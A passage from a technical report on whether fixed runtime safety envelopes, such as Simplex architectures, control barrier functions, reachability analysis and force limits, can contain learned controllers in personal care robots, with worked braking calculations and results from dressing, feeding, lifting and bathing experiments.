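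The 2024 draft answers the criticism only in part. Its wider scope now clearly covers a guide robot in a railway station, and it has clauses on people's awareness of robots, collisions and protection against unauthorized use, which all matter among strangers. But no clause heading mentions crowds, social norms or misbehavior, and the draft explicitly provides no requirements for robots in road traffic or robots that transport people. The new edition would therefore give the maker of the wheelchair in the airport example less guidance than the old one, and the maker of the station guide would still have to derive its requirements for crowds from its own risk assessment.

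## Can fixed safety limits contain a learned controller?

A manufacturer can avoid much of this difficulty by not relying on the learned policy for safety. ISO 13482 grades only safety functions, so the manufacturer can leave the policy unrated and put a *safety cage* around it. The cage is a monitor and a fallback controller that enforce a *runtime safety envelope*, a set of fixed limits on the robot's speed, force, position or state. The policy can issue any command, but the motors carry it out only while the robot stays within those limits.

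This is the best argument that the standard already accommodates learning. In the hallway example, a low laser scanner and a short braking program would determine whether the robot stops for the man on the floor, and an assessor could check both the same way as on a robot with no learned behavior. The results would not depend on the network's size or training data, so the cage may also save work when the manufacturer updates the policy.

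Some robot makers already separate safety limits from the learned controller. According to Robotics & Automation News' *Interview with Generative Bionics CEO* (2026), the Italian company Generative Bionics combines artificial intelligence with independent safety-critical control systems in its humanoid robot, which it plans to test in a shipyard in early 2027.

The argument depends on several demanding conditions. The cage must measure the hazard. Speed, distance and contact force are measurable, but an arm can hand someone descaler instead of cordial while moving slowly and gently, so avoiding that hazard depends entirely on the policy. The cage must also work independently of the policy and act early enough. The fallback must lead to a safe state from every situation in which the cage might use it. This is hardest in bodily care, where stopping can itself do harm.

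### The Simplex architecture

The usual design for a safety cage is the Simplex architecture, which *GURU* (2026), a paper on automating mission-critical engineering, credits to Sha's 2001 work. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) describes its three components. A high-performance controller, which in a care robot would be the learned policy, does the useful work. A high-assurance controller does something simple enough for engineers to prove safe, such as braking in a straight line. A decision module determines which controller runs the motors.

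In each control cycle, the decision module reads the sensors, predicts where the policy's next command would take the robot, and checks whether the high-assurance controller could still bring the robot to a safe state from there. If it couldn't, the module blocks the command and the high-assurance controller takes over immediately, while a safe state is still reachable. A monitor that waited for the robot to break a limit would usually act too late, because a robot moving at walking pace 10 cm from someone's shin cannot stop in time.

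The decision module returns control to the policy once the robot is safe and stable. If it does this too soon, the policy drives the robot toward the person again, the cage brakes again, and the robot lurches forward in small steps. Designers can prevent this by requiring a larger distance to return control to the policy than the distance that triggers the fallback.

Engineers disagree about which parts need proof. The tutorial *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes two schools of thought. One requires heavy verification of the fallback, the monitor and the decision logic, while the other assumes nothing about the fallback's safety. The second approach needs a monitor that checks a complete escape plan before every step. The first fits ISO 13482 better because it gives the assessor a small, fixed program to examine. In the tutorial's example of a fallback, an aircraft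 about to hit the ground performs a predefined maneuver, rolling upright and pulling up.

Simplex is older than modern neural networks, but it suits them well. In *Runtime Safety Assurance for Learning-enabled Control of Autonomous Driving Vehicles*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2021) applied it to a lane-changing policy trained by reinforcement learning. A verified unit switched between the policy and a fallback controller, which used velocity obstacles to rule out velocities that would lead to a collision. They proved the design correct and tested it in simulated dense traffic, where it stayed safe without losing performance even when the policy steered toward unsafe states. The proof depends on assumptions about how other vehicles move, and people in a kitchen move much less predictably than cars in a lane.

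Home robots also differ in what counts as a safe state. A four-wheeled base can stop, but a humanoid needs active control to stay standing, so cutting its power may drop it on someone. *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear* (Tangermann, 2026) describes another fallback, in which Agility Robotics' latest humanoid drops to its knees when a person comes around the corner. Kneeling reduces how far the robot could fall, but the maker would have to show that the robot can kneel safely from every posture the policy might put it in.

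### Independence

Independence means that no single cause can both make the policy issue a dangerous command and prevent the cage from catching it. A camera shared by the policy and the cage breaks this condition, because low sun through a window could blind both at once. A second copy of the same network would share the first one's mistakes, so *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) favors different algorithms or types of sensor. *GURU* reports that the nuclear industry's main concern about common causes of failure is a systematic software fault present in every identical copy, and that the established defense is diversity of design.

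In a care robot, the policy might use cameras while the cage uses a laser scanner or radar, its own processor and its own connection to the brakes. The policy should also be unable to change the cage's limits.

Even when the safety limits run on separate electronics, the learned policy can make them less effective by changing the robot's posture. Suppose the robot's center of gravity is 0.9 m above the floor. Braking at 0.8 m/s² tips the robot forward if its center of gravity is less than 0.9 × 0.8/9.81 ≈ 0.07 m behind the point where the front wheels touch the floor. A policy that stretches out the arm with a full kettle could move the center of gravity that far forward, and an emergency stop would then topple the robot onto the person in front of it.

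The cage therefore has to restrict the arm's posture at speed, or brake earlier and more gently. *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) organizes such dependencies by giving each component a contract that states what it assumes about the others and what it guarantees in return. The base's cage could assume that the arm stays folded above a certain speed, and the arm's cage would have to guarantee it.

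### From measured distance to permitted speed

Suppose a robot base moves at 0.6 m/s, reacts in 0.2 s and brakes at 0.8 m/s². It covers 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12 m before the brakes act and 0.6²/(2 × 0.8) = 0.225 m while braking, so it must begin stopping at least 0.345 m from a wall. It needs more room if a person is walking toward it at 1 m/s. The robot takes 0.2 s to react and 0.75 s to brake, and the person covers another 0.95 m in that time, so the fixed safety limit must trigger the stop when they are about 1.3 m apart.

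The cage uses this calculation in reverse, to find the highest speed from which the robot could still stop. Let d be the measured distance, v the robot's speed, w the person's walking speed, T the reaction time, a the braking deceleration and C a margin for error. The robot can stop in time if

d ≥ C + vT + v²/2a + w(T + v/a).

Solving for v gives the permitted speed:

v_max = √(w² + (aT)² + 2a(d − C)) − aT − w.

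Parma, Tonola and colleagues (2026), in *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions*, give the same formula as the classical rule for *speed and separation monitoring*, a method in the industrial robot standard ISO 10218 that slows a robot down as people approach. For the base in the example, which never exceeds 0.6 m/s, the rule gives these speeds:

| Measured distance | Person standing still, no margin | Person walking at 1 m/s, no margin | Person walking at 1 m/s, 0.3 m margin |
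|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6 m | 0.60 m/s | 0.60 m/s | 0.60 m/s |
| 1.3 m | 0.60 m/s | 0.60 m/s | 0.46 m/s |
| 1.0 m | 0.60 m/s | 0.46 m/s | 0.30 m/s |
| 0.8 m | 0.60 m/s | 0.36 m/s | 0.19 m/s |
| 0.5 m | 0.60 m/s | 0.19 m/s | Stop |
| 0.3 m | 0.55 m/s | 0.07 m/s | Stop |

If the policy commands 0.6 m/s when the person is 0.8 m away, the cage reduces the speed sent to the motors to 0.19 m/s in the most cautious case. It does not need information about why the policy commanded a higher speed.

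Most of the quantities in the formula need certified values. For d, the manufacturer has to show that the sensor detects people, including those lying down or wearing dark clothes, at a stated range and with a known error. T must be the longest possible delay from detection to braking, and a must be the weakest braking expected with a full load, worn brakes and a loose rug on a sloping floor. The speed sensor, the program and the connection to the brakes are part of the same safety function and together have to meet its performance level.

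A reaction time of 0.4 s instead of 0.2 s adds 0.32 m to the required distance, and braking at 0.6 m/s² instead of 0.8 m/s² adds almost exactly the same amount. The margin C has to cover uncertainty in these values. *Learning-Based Safety-Aware Task Scheduling for Efficient Human-Robot Collaboration* (2025) notes that the distances in ISO 10218-2 are lower bounds, which the integrator has to increase to suit the sensors and the particular risk analysis.

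The walking speed w, however, is an assumption the manufacturer has to justify, because no laboratory can certify how fast someone will walk. Parma and colleagues use 1.6 m/s for their industrial arm, and at that speed the base in the example would need nearly 1.9 m instead of 1.3 m. Even then, the rule guarantees only that the robot is standing still when the person reaches it, and someone with poor eyesight can still trip over it.

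Doorways and corners in homes also block the scanner's view. If the view ends at a door frame 0.5 m ahead, cautious fixed limits have to allow for the possibility that someone is about to walk through, which restricts the robot to 0.19 m/s even without a margin. Many rooms are too small for 1.3 m of clear space on every side, so the robot would move slowly for much of the day. A manufacturer might be tempted to assume that people walk more slowly, and an assessor should look closely at that assumption.

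Fixed safety limits also slow factory robots. In simulations lasting 15,000 seconds, Parma and colleagues had an industrial arm repeat a task while recorded human movements played back around it. With the classical rule, the arm averaged 15% of its normal speed and completed 41 laps. With their controller, it completed 789, because the controller predicted the smallest distance between person and arm during a stop, taking the person's acceleration into account, and could also move the arm slightly off its path. The arm reached 93% of the intended waypoints with their controller, compared with 100% under the classical rule. It followed a programmed path instead of a learned policy, but fixed limits would slow a learned policy in the same way.

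### Control barrier functions

The faster controller used a *control barrier function*, a more flexible way of enforcing an envelope. Engineers choose a function h(x) of the robot's state x that is zero or positive when the state is safe and negative when it is not. The filter then accepts only commands that satisfy

dh/dt ≥ −αh, with α > 0.

Under this condition, h can shrink by at most a fixed proportion per unit of time, so it never falls below h(0)e^(−αt) and never becomes negative. The robot may approach the boundary of the safe set, but more and more slowly.

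For example, let h = d − 0.4 m, so the robot must stay at least 0.4 m away from a stationary person, and let α be 1 per second. The condition then limits the approach speed to (d − 0.4) m/s, with d in metres. At a distance of 1 m the robot may approach at 0.6 m/s, and at 0.5 m only at 0.1 m/s. A larger α permits a faster approach but requires harder braking near the 0.4 m limit.

In every cycle, the filter solves a small optimization problem to find the command u that minimizes ‖u − u_policy‖² subject to the condition dh/dt ≥ −αh. If the policy's command is already safe, it passes through unchanged. Otherwise the filter makes the smallest sufficient correction. Suppose a base that can move in any direction receives a command of 0.5 m/s toward the person and 0.3 m/s sideways, and the limit on approach is 0.2 m/s. The filter cuts the approach speed to 0.2 m/s and leaves the sideways speed unchanged,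 so the robot goes around the person instead of stopping.

The simple function above wrongly assumes that the robot can change speed instantly. A better choice for a stationary obstacle is h = d − v²/2a, the distance left over after a full stop. The margin can include the reaction delay. Under full braking, v falls at the rate a, so dh/dt = −v + v = 0, which satisfies the condition whenever h ≥ 0. Full braking is therefore always a safe command, so the function has a built-in fallback. An assessor should look for this property first.

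Without it, the optimization may have no solution just when a person is closest. When that happens, Parma and colleagues' controller brakes as hard as the motors allow. The filter in *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards* (Agarwal, 2026) instead executes the policy's original command and logs the event, so it gives no protection when it cannot find a safe command. Agarwal acknowledges that this is not a certified fallback and treats the filter's benefit as an experimental result. A filter of this kind could not serve as a safety function, even if it performed well on average.

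Numerical solvers can also miss their deadlines. In Parma and colleagues' tests, the solver missed its 2-millisecond deadline in 0.0004% of cycles, or about seven times an hour at 500 cycles per second. Each time, the controller repeated its previous command. Repeating a command for 2 milliseconds is nearly always harmless, but PL d permits at most one dangerous failure per million hours, so the manufacturer would need to show convincingly that none of these events counts as dangerous. The speed formula needs only a square root, which a table of precomputed values could replace.

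Barrier functions also depend on predictions about people. During a test on the real arm, h sometimes became negative while the arm was still moving toward the person, because the person's movement departed from the estimate too quickly. The arm then braked or backed away. Parma and colleagues suggest a larger margin, but that would also slow the arm.

### Reachability analysis and shielding

*Reachability analysis* handles the uncertainty more directly, by calculating every state the robot could get into. It starts from the measured state, allowing for measurement error, and accounts for every command the policy might give during the next cycle and every movement the person might make under the stated assumptions. If all the resulting states are safe and the fallback could still keep the robot safe from each of them, the policy keeps control for another cycle. Otherwise the fallback takes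 over.

Suppose the cage in the earlier example checks the base every 0.1 s, and the policy could accelerate the base by up to 0.5 m/s². Within one cycle, the base could travel 0.0625 m and reach 0.65 m/s, and it would then need another 0.394 m to stop. The cage therefore has to intervene about 0.46 m from a wall, instead of 0.345 m. With the extra 11 cm, the network doesn't need to be analyzed, because the calculation already covers its worst possible command.

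In *Safety from Fast, In-the-Loop Reachability with Application to UAVs*, Llanes, Abate and Coogan reduce computation by calculating only the states that the fallback controller could reach. They repeat the calculation continually during flight to keep two drones from colliding. The main weakness of such methods is excessive caution, because worst cases accumulate. In *Searching for Optimal Runtime Assurance via Reachability and Reinforcement Learning*, Miller, Zeitler and colleagues (2023) say that existing designs are well known to be too conservative and can in principle still allow violations. They used reinforcement learning to find a switching rule that leaves the untrusted controller in charge more often while keeping the guarantee.

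*Shielding* moves most of the calculation to the design stage. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, by Koenighofer, Bloem and colleagues, reviews it as a way to provide provable safety during and after training. Typically, engineers first write a safety rule and a simplified model of the robot and its surroundings with a limited number of states. An algorithm then finds the states from which the robot can always continue to obey the rule, and the actions that keep it in those states. While the robot runs, the shield removes all other actions and the policy chooses from the rest. With a person 1 m away, for example, the shield might remove "accelerate" and leave "slow down" and "turn". The proof applies only to the model, so it doesn't cover encounters with a cat if the model leaves cats out.

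A safeguard that operates during training can let a robot learn outside simulation. Srouji, Thomas and colleagues (2022) combined automatic emergency braking with a learned policy that corrects an operator's steering in *SAFER*, and trained the system on real mobile robots indoors. It had a higher average speed, fewer crashes and fewer emergency interventions than several alternatives. The learned policy reduced the need for emergency braking, which suggests that a good policy makes a safeguard less disruptive.

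The same idea works for robot arms. In *X-Safe*, Beaudin, Krasowski and colleagues (2026) restrict a policy's choices to regions around the arm's current position that have a probabilistic guarantee against collision. Their method reduced performance by less than half as much as the best earlier safeguard did. They criticize fallbacks that rely on stopping, because these delay the task.

### Filters around learned navigation

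*Distilling Privileged Control Barrier Functions into RGB-Only Safety Filters* (Yoo, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports the experiment closest to a care robot in a hallway. It tested three learned navigation policies on a wheeled robot with one forward-facing camera, in an outdoor area, a lobby and a library. People walked around while the robot tried to reach its goal. The robot made 90 trips without a safety filter and 90 with one.

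The filter reduced trips ending in a collision from 51 to 19, and collisions with people from 29 to 10. With fewer collisions, the number of trips that reached the goal rose from 37 to 62. However, the number that ran past the time limit also rose, from two to nine.

The filter began as a conventional barrier function in a simulator, with access to the positions of the robot and the obstacles. Yoo and colleagues then trained a neural network to imitate it from camera images. Even with the original version, the robot hit the simulated person in 7.3% of trials, compared with 21.6% without a filter. That version considered only people who had appeared in one of the last three sampled camera images, and it had to estimate their speed. When the researchers removed its allowance for errors in that estimate, the collision rate rose to 12.1%. A narrow field of view therefore probably limits any filter,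 regardless of its mathematics.

This filter could not serve as the certified cage in the argument above. It relies on images from the policy's own camera, and it is itself a neural network, which raises the separate question of whether a learned component can perform a safety function. A filter that still allows a collision on one trip in five is also far from adequate for a frail person's home. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026) similarly reports that learned filters working from images still had high collision rates on grabbing and wiping tasks.

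Factories usually rely on simpler equipment that measures distance with 2D laser scanners. *Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing* (2026) finds these conventional systems overly conservative and hard to use in tight spaces, where objects block the beams, and replaces them with a learned monitor that selects normal speed, reduced speed or a stop. Homes are tight spaces too, so a manufacturer of home robots will face the same pressure to give up the sensor that is easiest to certify.

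### Filters around learned manipulation

Arms are harder to contain, because every part of them can hit something and many tasks require touching objects. Agarwal put a barrier filter around π0.5, the vision-language-action model that Physical Intelligence tested in unfamiliar homes. The filter represents the gripper, wrist and forearm as five ellipsoids and keeps them away from a sixth, which encloses the hazard and moves with it. In simulation, the arm disturbed the hazard in 65.6% of episodes without the filter and 27.3% with it, while task success barely changed. On a real arm, with a bottle or box in the way, the filter reduced contacts from 11 to 3 in 16 episodes, but completed tasks also fell from 13 to 11.

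*VLPSA* (Wilkinson, Fourney and colleagues, 2026) protects the whole arm and any object in its grip. Its filter builds a three-dimensional map of occupied space and derives the barrier function from that map, so no one has to decide in advance which object is the hazard. In simulation, the filter raised collision avoidance from 23.1% to 91.2%, but only to 76.7% when it ignored the object in the gripper. That difference matters for a robot that carries knives or hot drinks.

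| Experiment | Runs with a collision, without filter | With filter | Task success, without filter | With filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yoo and colleagues, simulation | 47% | 14% | 49% | 74% |
| Yoo and colleagues, real robot | 57% | 21% | 41% | 69% |
| Agarwal, simulation | 66% | 27% | 63% | 61% |
| Agarwal, real arm | 69% | 19% | 81% | 69% |
| Wilkinson and colleagues, simulation | 77% | 9% | 49% | 56% |

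The rows are not directly comparable because the experiments count collisions differently. Agarwal's simulation, for example, counts any disturbance that moves the hazard by more than 1 mm. Collisions fell sharply in all five, and success sometimes rose too. But the averages hide some drops in success. In Wilkinson and colleagues' tests with varied target objects, success fell from 49.5% to 39.0%, partly because the policy repeatedly attempted to pick up an object that the filter blocked it from touching.

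In Agarwal's tests on the real arm, someone carried the hazard across the arm's path by hand, but the filter protected only the object. Wilkinson and colleagues had a person and a ball repeatedly enter the workspace of a real arm while it moved a banana into a bowl. The arm completed the task twice in one continuous trial, and the barrier function stayed positive throughout. This is encouraging, but one trial is little evidence about rare failures. The equipment included two laser scanners and two stereo cameras for a single table. Wilkinson and colleagues also note that the system can handle obstacles only up to a certain speed, because the map takes time to update and the arm may not be able to move away in time.

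These filters also contain exceptions that a certifier would have to examine. An arm that avoided every object could never pick one up, so Wilkinson and colleagues use a learned object detector to remove the banana and the bowl from the map. If the detector mistook a hand for the banana, the filter would stop protecting the hand. Agarwal's system uses a vision-language model to identify the hazard, and in 6 of 624 episodes the filter guarded the wrong object. In both systems, a learned component determines what the barrier protects, so the filter is less independent than it looks.

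### How much the cage has to catch

*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) says such a design is meant to limit the learned controller's authority, not to verify the controller itself. The controller keeps its authority only while the assumptions behind the safety argument hold. If the controller has no safety rating at all, safety therefore depends entirely on the fixed limits.

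That burden is heavy when the policy often creates dangerous situations. The rate of accidents the cage fails to prevent is the rate at which the policy creates these situations, multiplied by the share the cage misses. Suppose a robot that runs around the clock makes one dangerous approach a day. If the cage misses 1 in 100, a dangerous approach gets through about every hundred days. At worst, PL d permits a safety function one dangerous failure in about 114 years. To match that rate, the cage could miss only 1 in 42,000 approaches. If the policy made one dangerous approach a year instead, the cage could miss 1 in 114.

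The performance level does not fully account for these misses, because the cage can also have functional insufficiencies. Even when everything works as designed, a scanner's beam can pass over a man on the floor, or a child can run in when the cage assumes a walking speed of 1 m/s. But engineers can list the cage's assumptions on a page and test each one, which they cannot do for a neural network.

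For a slow wheeled base, that list is short enough for the argument to work under the 2014 edition. The manufacturer needs a scanner that covers the floor, a proven braking distance, a defensible assumption about how fast people walk, and an arm that cannot tip the robot over during a stop. Customers would have to accept a robot that moves slowly through doorways. For an arm working among household objects, the filters tested so far rely on perception that falls well short of what a safety function requires. A manufacturer would do better to start with inherently safe design, using a light arm and weak motors, so that collisions the fixed limits fail to prevent do little damage.

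## Where do fixed limits fall short in bodily care?

A light arm with weak motors suits a robot that carries tea, but it cannot lift a person out of bed. The safety cage has a similar weakness because it is mostly designed to prevent contact. A robot that washes, dresses, feeds or lifts someone touches that person on purpose, sometimes for minutes at a time, and a laser scanner's distance reading is of little use during that contact. The cage can still limit speed, force and position, but its designer has to find out how much force the person can bear, and the fallback has to leave the person safe at whatever point the task stops.

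### Stopping halfway through a lift

Suppose a robot has raised a 70 kg man from his bed and is turning him toward a wheelchair when its monitor detects a fault. If the arms hold still, he hangs in them until somebody comes. If the motors lose power, he may fall. In GRASP Lab's *What it will take to make AI-enabled robots safer*, the researcher Robey says that shutting down at predefined limits was often enough in the past because designers could anticipate most risks. During a lift, however, shutting down could be the wrong response even though the risk of a fall is easy to foresee.

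A robot on two legs might also fall on him. In *A Pathway Study for Future Humanoid Standards*, Prather and Keller (2025) report that a study group of the engineering association IEEE calls stability the critical bottleneck for humanoids, because most robot standards assume a machine that is fixed in place or stays upright without active control. The average current humanoid is 163 cm tall and weighs 66 kg, and nearly all have hard shells. After a catastrophic failure, such a machine is likely to topple or slump onto whatever is beneath it, including toddlers and elderly people. If its mass were concentrated 0.9 m above its feet, it would tip from a 3° lean to a 30° lean in about 0.9 s, which leaves a fallback controller very little time to act.

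Prather says in *The Future of Humanoid Standards* that no current standard fully addresses the risks of dynamic balance, although ISO is working on this. Prather and Keller also say that helping an elderly person out of bed goes beyond the current standard for collaborative robots, which are industrial robots that work close to people.

Engineers can respond by planning the ways out of a task as carefully as the task itself. Gill-Lakhowal (2026), in *Physical AI Safety*, makes this case for industrial robots, where stopping midway through an action can also create new risks. The designers define approved exit states, withdraw the robot's authorization at random points during tests, and compare what it does with the plan. They also document how quickly the withdrawal reaches the motors. For the lift, such a plan might look like this:

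| When the fault occurs | Approved exit |
|---|---|
| The arms are under the man, but the bed still carries his weight | Relax the arms and withdraw them |
| The robot has raised him above the bed | Lower him back onto the bed |
| He is between the bed and the chair | Move slowly to the nearer of the two and lower him |
| He is partly seated | Finish lowering him and support his back until he is stable |

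These exits need hardware that still works after the fault. Brakes that lock when the power fails can hold the man, and a manual release lets a carer lower him slowly. A wide wheeled base removes most of the risk that the robot itself will tip over.

Random tests may miss a short dangerous moment. If the exit fails only during one half-second of a 40-second transfer, each random test has a 1 in 80 chance of finding the fault, and the laboratory needs about 240 tests for a 95% chance of finding it. Deliberately testing each change of stage would be more efficient.

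That only works if the stages are known. A conventional patient hoist lifts everyone in much the same way, but a learned policy might choose a different hold each time, and the exits would have to work from all of them. The manufacturer could limit the policy to a few approved holds, but the policy would then lose some of the flexibility that made it attractive.

Feeding poses the same problem on a smaller scale, since a robot that stops at the wrong moment leaves a fork in someone's mouth. The system in *In-Mouth Robotic Bite Transfer with Visual and Haptic Sensing* (2022) aborted its motion when force on the fork exceeded 3 N, roughly the weight of 300 g, and its compliant controller let the arm give way under pressure. A stiff arm that stopped would hold the fork in place while the person coughed. The 11 able-bodied participants had an emergency stop button, and a supervisor confirmed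 each major phase before the robot moved toward them. Someone who lives alone and cannot move their hands would have neither protection.

### How much force a body can bear

ISO (2014) acknowledged the lack of recognized pain and injury limits for impacts. Researchers have since taken many measurements, mostly for factory use. The main reference is ISO/TS 15066, a specification for collaborative robots that lists force and pressure limits for 29 body locations. *A Statistical Model to Determine Biomechanical Limits for Physically Safe Interactions* (Behrens, Pliske and colleagues, 2022) describes most of those limits as preliminary because they come from unverified data in the literature.

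Behrens and colleagues tested 112 people at 28 locations on the body. For pinching, a machine pressed a small block into the body at 1 mm per second until the person felt slight pain and released the load with a switch. For impacts, a pendulum struck the person at gradually increasing speeds. Men and women had different thresholds in some body regions, so the model calculates limits for a mixed group of workers. The study's doctors excluded the neck muscle because a blow there could damage vital nerves. A robot that washes someone or pulls a sweater over their head touches this delicate area, but the study provides no limit for it.

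People differ widely in how much force they can bear before it hurts. *Assessment of Pain Onset and Maximum Bearable Pain Thresholds* reports tests on 29 body parts of 40 men. The average force at which pain began ranged from 24 N to 107 N, depending on the body part. For the most sensitive part, the standard deviation was 17 N, so a limit set at the average would hurt many of the men, and a limit one standard deviation lower would be only 7 N. The thresholds also varied with age and body mass index. *Assessment of pressure pain thresholds in collisions with collaborative robots* (Park, Han and colleagues, 2019) reports tests at 15 sites on the bodies of 90 people, also all men. A frail 85-year-old woman is unlike these men, and unlike the workers for whom Behrens and colleagues calculated their limits.

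The shape and duration of the contact matter too. *Evaluation of force pain thresholds to ensure collision safety* calls for limits that account for different contact surfaces, but its tests covered only two surfaces and two body locations. For rubbing, ISO's test report for personal care robots adopted a curve that falls from about 40–45 kPa after 3 minutes to 25–30 kPa after 23 minutes. *Safety Assessment of Rehabilitation Robots* notes that these values come from pig skin and that human skin may react differently.

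All the pain studies also rely on pain beginning before injury. Park and colleagues state this as an assumption, and Behrens and colleagues confirmed it on their participants' arms and legs before testing more sensitive places. The assumption is doubtful for people with brittle bones or very thin skin, and it does not hold for someone who has lost feeling in their legs.

The usual way to allow for frailty is to reduce the limits by a safety factor. In *A Physics-Consistent Benchmark for Contact-Rich Human-Robot Interaction in Assistive Care*, He, Yuan and colleagues (2026) multiplied the pinching limits of Behrens and colleagues by 0.35, which lowered them from 100 N to 35 N for the forearm and upper arm, and from 60 N to 21 N for the abdomen. They describe the factor as conservative but did not measure it. No such factor can make these limits suitable for lifting, because the robot has to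 carry the man's entire weight, about 690 N. The designer must instead spread the load over a large area and limit pressure.

These data do not cover a falling humanoid. The pendulum in the pain study delivered at most about 13 J at its heavier test weight, whereas a 66 kg robot releases about 580 J when its center of gravity drops by 0.9 m.

Soft construction helps when the right force is uncertain. If the robot and its washing tool have a combined stiffness of 5,000 N/m, misjudging the position of someone's arm by 1 cm adds 50 N of force. At 500 N/m, the same mistake adds only 5 N. For this reason, the bed-bathing robot in *RABBIT* (Madan, Valdez and colleagues, 2024) has a tool with soft sponges on springs, in addition to a compliant controller. The researchers also adjusted the force before the trials if a participant found it uncomfortable. A manufacturer could do the same in the home,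 within fixed upper limits, although fitting a robot to one person over time raises other problems.

### Force limits in dressing experiments

Dressing offers the clearest test of a force limit on a learned policy. In *Force-Constrained Visual Policy*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2023) trained a policy in simulation to pull a sleeve up a person's arm using camera data. Because simulators poorly model the force of cloth on skin, they trained a second network on real measurements to predict the force each possible movement would cause. The robot discarded candidate movements with a predicted force above 5.4 N and carried out the remaining one the policy rated highest. A separate rule ended the trial if the measured force exceeded 15 N.

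The researchers compared three methods in 240 trials with ten participants aged 19 to 36, who held their arms still. The sleeve covered an average of 81% of the arm with the force limit and 71% without it. The average excess over the limit was 0.09 N, compared with 0.34–0.39 N for the other two methods. Limiting the force improved the dressing because it steered the robot away from movements that would snag the cloth.

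But the robot could exceed the limit. Some forces exceeded 5.4 N because the prediction was wrong. In 4% of time steps, or about two seconds of a typical trial, none of the sampled movements had a predicted force below the limit, so the robot carried out the one with the lowest prediction. The sensor was in the robot's wrist, so it could not distinguish 10 N of friction spread along a sleeve from 10 N on a finger caught in the cuff.

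In *Force-Modulated Visual Policy for Robot-Assisted Dressing with Arm Motions*, Hao, Wang and colleagues (2025) dropped the assumption that the person keeps still. In their simulations, people raised an arm, reached for a pocket or scratched their head while the robot dressed them. With these movements, the force filter of Sun and colleagues made almost no difference to how far the sleeve got, because the arm's future position was uncertain and the cloth could pull in ways the model did not anticipate. Hao and colleagues instead gave the force measurements directly to the policy and trained it further on real dressing trials.

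| Experiment | Policy without force data | Policy with force filter | Policy with force as an input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues, simulation, arm still | 77% | 74% | 58% |
| Sun and colleagues, real people, arm still | 71% | 81% | Not tested |
| Hao and colleagues, simulation, arm moving | 36% | 37% | 64% |

The figures show how much of the whole arm the sleeve covered, except in the last row, which covers only the upper arm. In a study with 12 people aged 21 to 39, the new policy covered 85% of the whole arm on average over 168 trials with moving arms. A fixed limit ended a trial if the force exceeded 18 N, but below that limit the learned policy controlled how hard the robot pulled. This undermines the containment argument, because the most successful robot for dressing people who move relied on the policy for gentleness and used the fixed limit only in emergencies.

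The robot also took about a second for each step. A person's arm in spasm can move a long way in that time, so the robot's compliance has to absorb the movement until the policy responds.

### Harm within the limits

A robot can harm someone without exceeding any speed or force limit, for example by handing them descaler instead of cordial, or the wrong pills. Rachman, Lemon and Brady (2026), in *What “Safe Robot” Means*, imagine a care home in 2036 where humanoid robots carry pots of coffee, bring residents water for their pills and run a bath that one resident wants "nice and toasty". If the robot makes the bath too hot, it may scald the resident without touching them.

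Even when the harm involves contact, force can be a poor measure of it. *Balancing Efficiency and Comfort in Robot-Assisted Bite Transfer* (2021) observes that an ordinary bite often puts noticeably more force on the fork than the minor contacts that make feeding uncomfortable. A threshold low enough to detect the discomfort would therefore interrupt the meal at almost every bite. Light pressure can also become uncomfortable if it lasts, yet a spoon that presses on a lip at 2 N for ten seconds would never trigger a 3 N stop. For this reason, *Simulating Safe Bite Transfer in Robot-Assisted Feeding* (2025) adds up the force over the whole transfer as well as recording its peak.

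Preventing many of these harms takes a different sensor more than a better policy. A thermometer can keep a robot from serving a drink above a set temperature, and a thermostatic valve can limit the temperature of the bath whatever the robot does. For medicine, a simple program can compare a code on the packet with the prescription, like the check on the bottle of cordial. An assessor can test each of these safeguards in the ordinary way. But someone has to think of each hazard beforehand. For example, the code check would still approve the right packet if the resident's daughter had given her the same pills an hour ago.

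A more general approach derives the limits from the situation. Wu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Embodiment Meets Environment*, point out that a knife near a person is dangerous when the blade points toward them and may be safe when it points away. Their system builds a three-dimensional map of the robot, the people and the objects in the room, and turns rules about them into limits on the robot's movement. Hard limits, such as keeping 10 cm away from people while cutting, always apply. Soft limits, such as not blocking someone's view of the television, come from a language model, and the robot may relax them when necessary.

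The system can express rules about distance, region, orientation and velocity. These rules cover the knife, but not the temperature of a drink or the contents of a pill bottle. Limits that vary with the situation can cover more hazards than fixed ones, but this system uses learned detectors to identify objects, so it is less independent than a fixed cage.

### Too cautious to help

A robot can satisfy a force limit by barely touching the person. In the bathing benchmark, He and colleagues simulated a person in bed with soft tissue and joints that move when pushed, and adjusted the simulation to match measurements on a medical manikin. They tested three control methods, each in 140 attempts to touch, push or scrub the forearm, upper arm or abdomen.

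None of the methods tested was reliably both gentle and useful. A program that used a language model to choose among predefined movements completed 102 tasks, but only 79 without too much force or contact in the wrong place. VoxPoser, which uses language models to plan a path through space, made lighter and steadier contact but completed only 28% of its tasks. The vision-language-action model π0.5, which had no training for this work, completed one task, and that run failed the safety check.

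Too little force can also do harm. Madan and colleagues warn that soap or water left on the skin can irritate it and encourage microbial growth. Eleven of their 12 participants had no mobility limitations. The twelfth, a 45-year-old with multiple sclerosis, said the greatest discomfort came from soap and water left under the arm. A hazard analysis limited to excessive force would miss this complaint.

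Caution does not even guarantee low forces, because a robot that pulls gently in the wrong direction still gets the sleeve caught. Sun and colleagues also simulated a method that chose movements by minimizing the predicted force, without using the vision policy. It covered only 51% of the arm, and its average excess force was still about four-fifths that of the policy with no force data.

A single force limit for the whole robot is also too crude. *High Fidelity Capture, Reconstruction, and Transfer of Human Demonstrations for Robot-Assisted Bathing* (2026) finds that steadying a person's body takes substantially more force than wiping, and suggests that a robot's two arms may need to differ. A limit low enough for the wiping hand would prevent the other hand from holding the person steady. Separate limits for each arm and each stage of the task would be easy to write and still fairly easy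 to test.

### Safety as a relation

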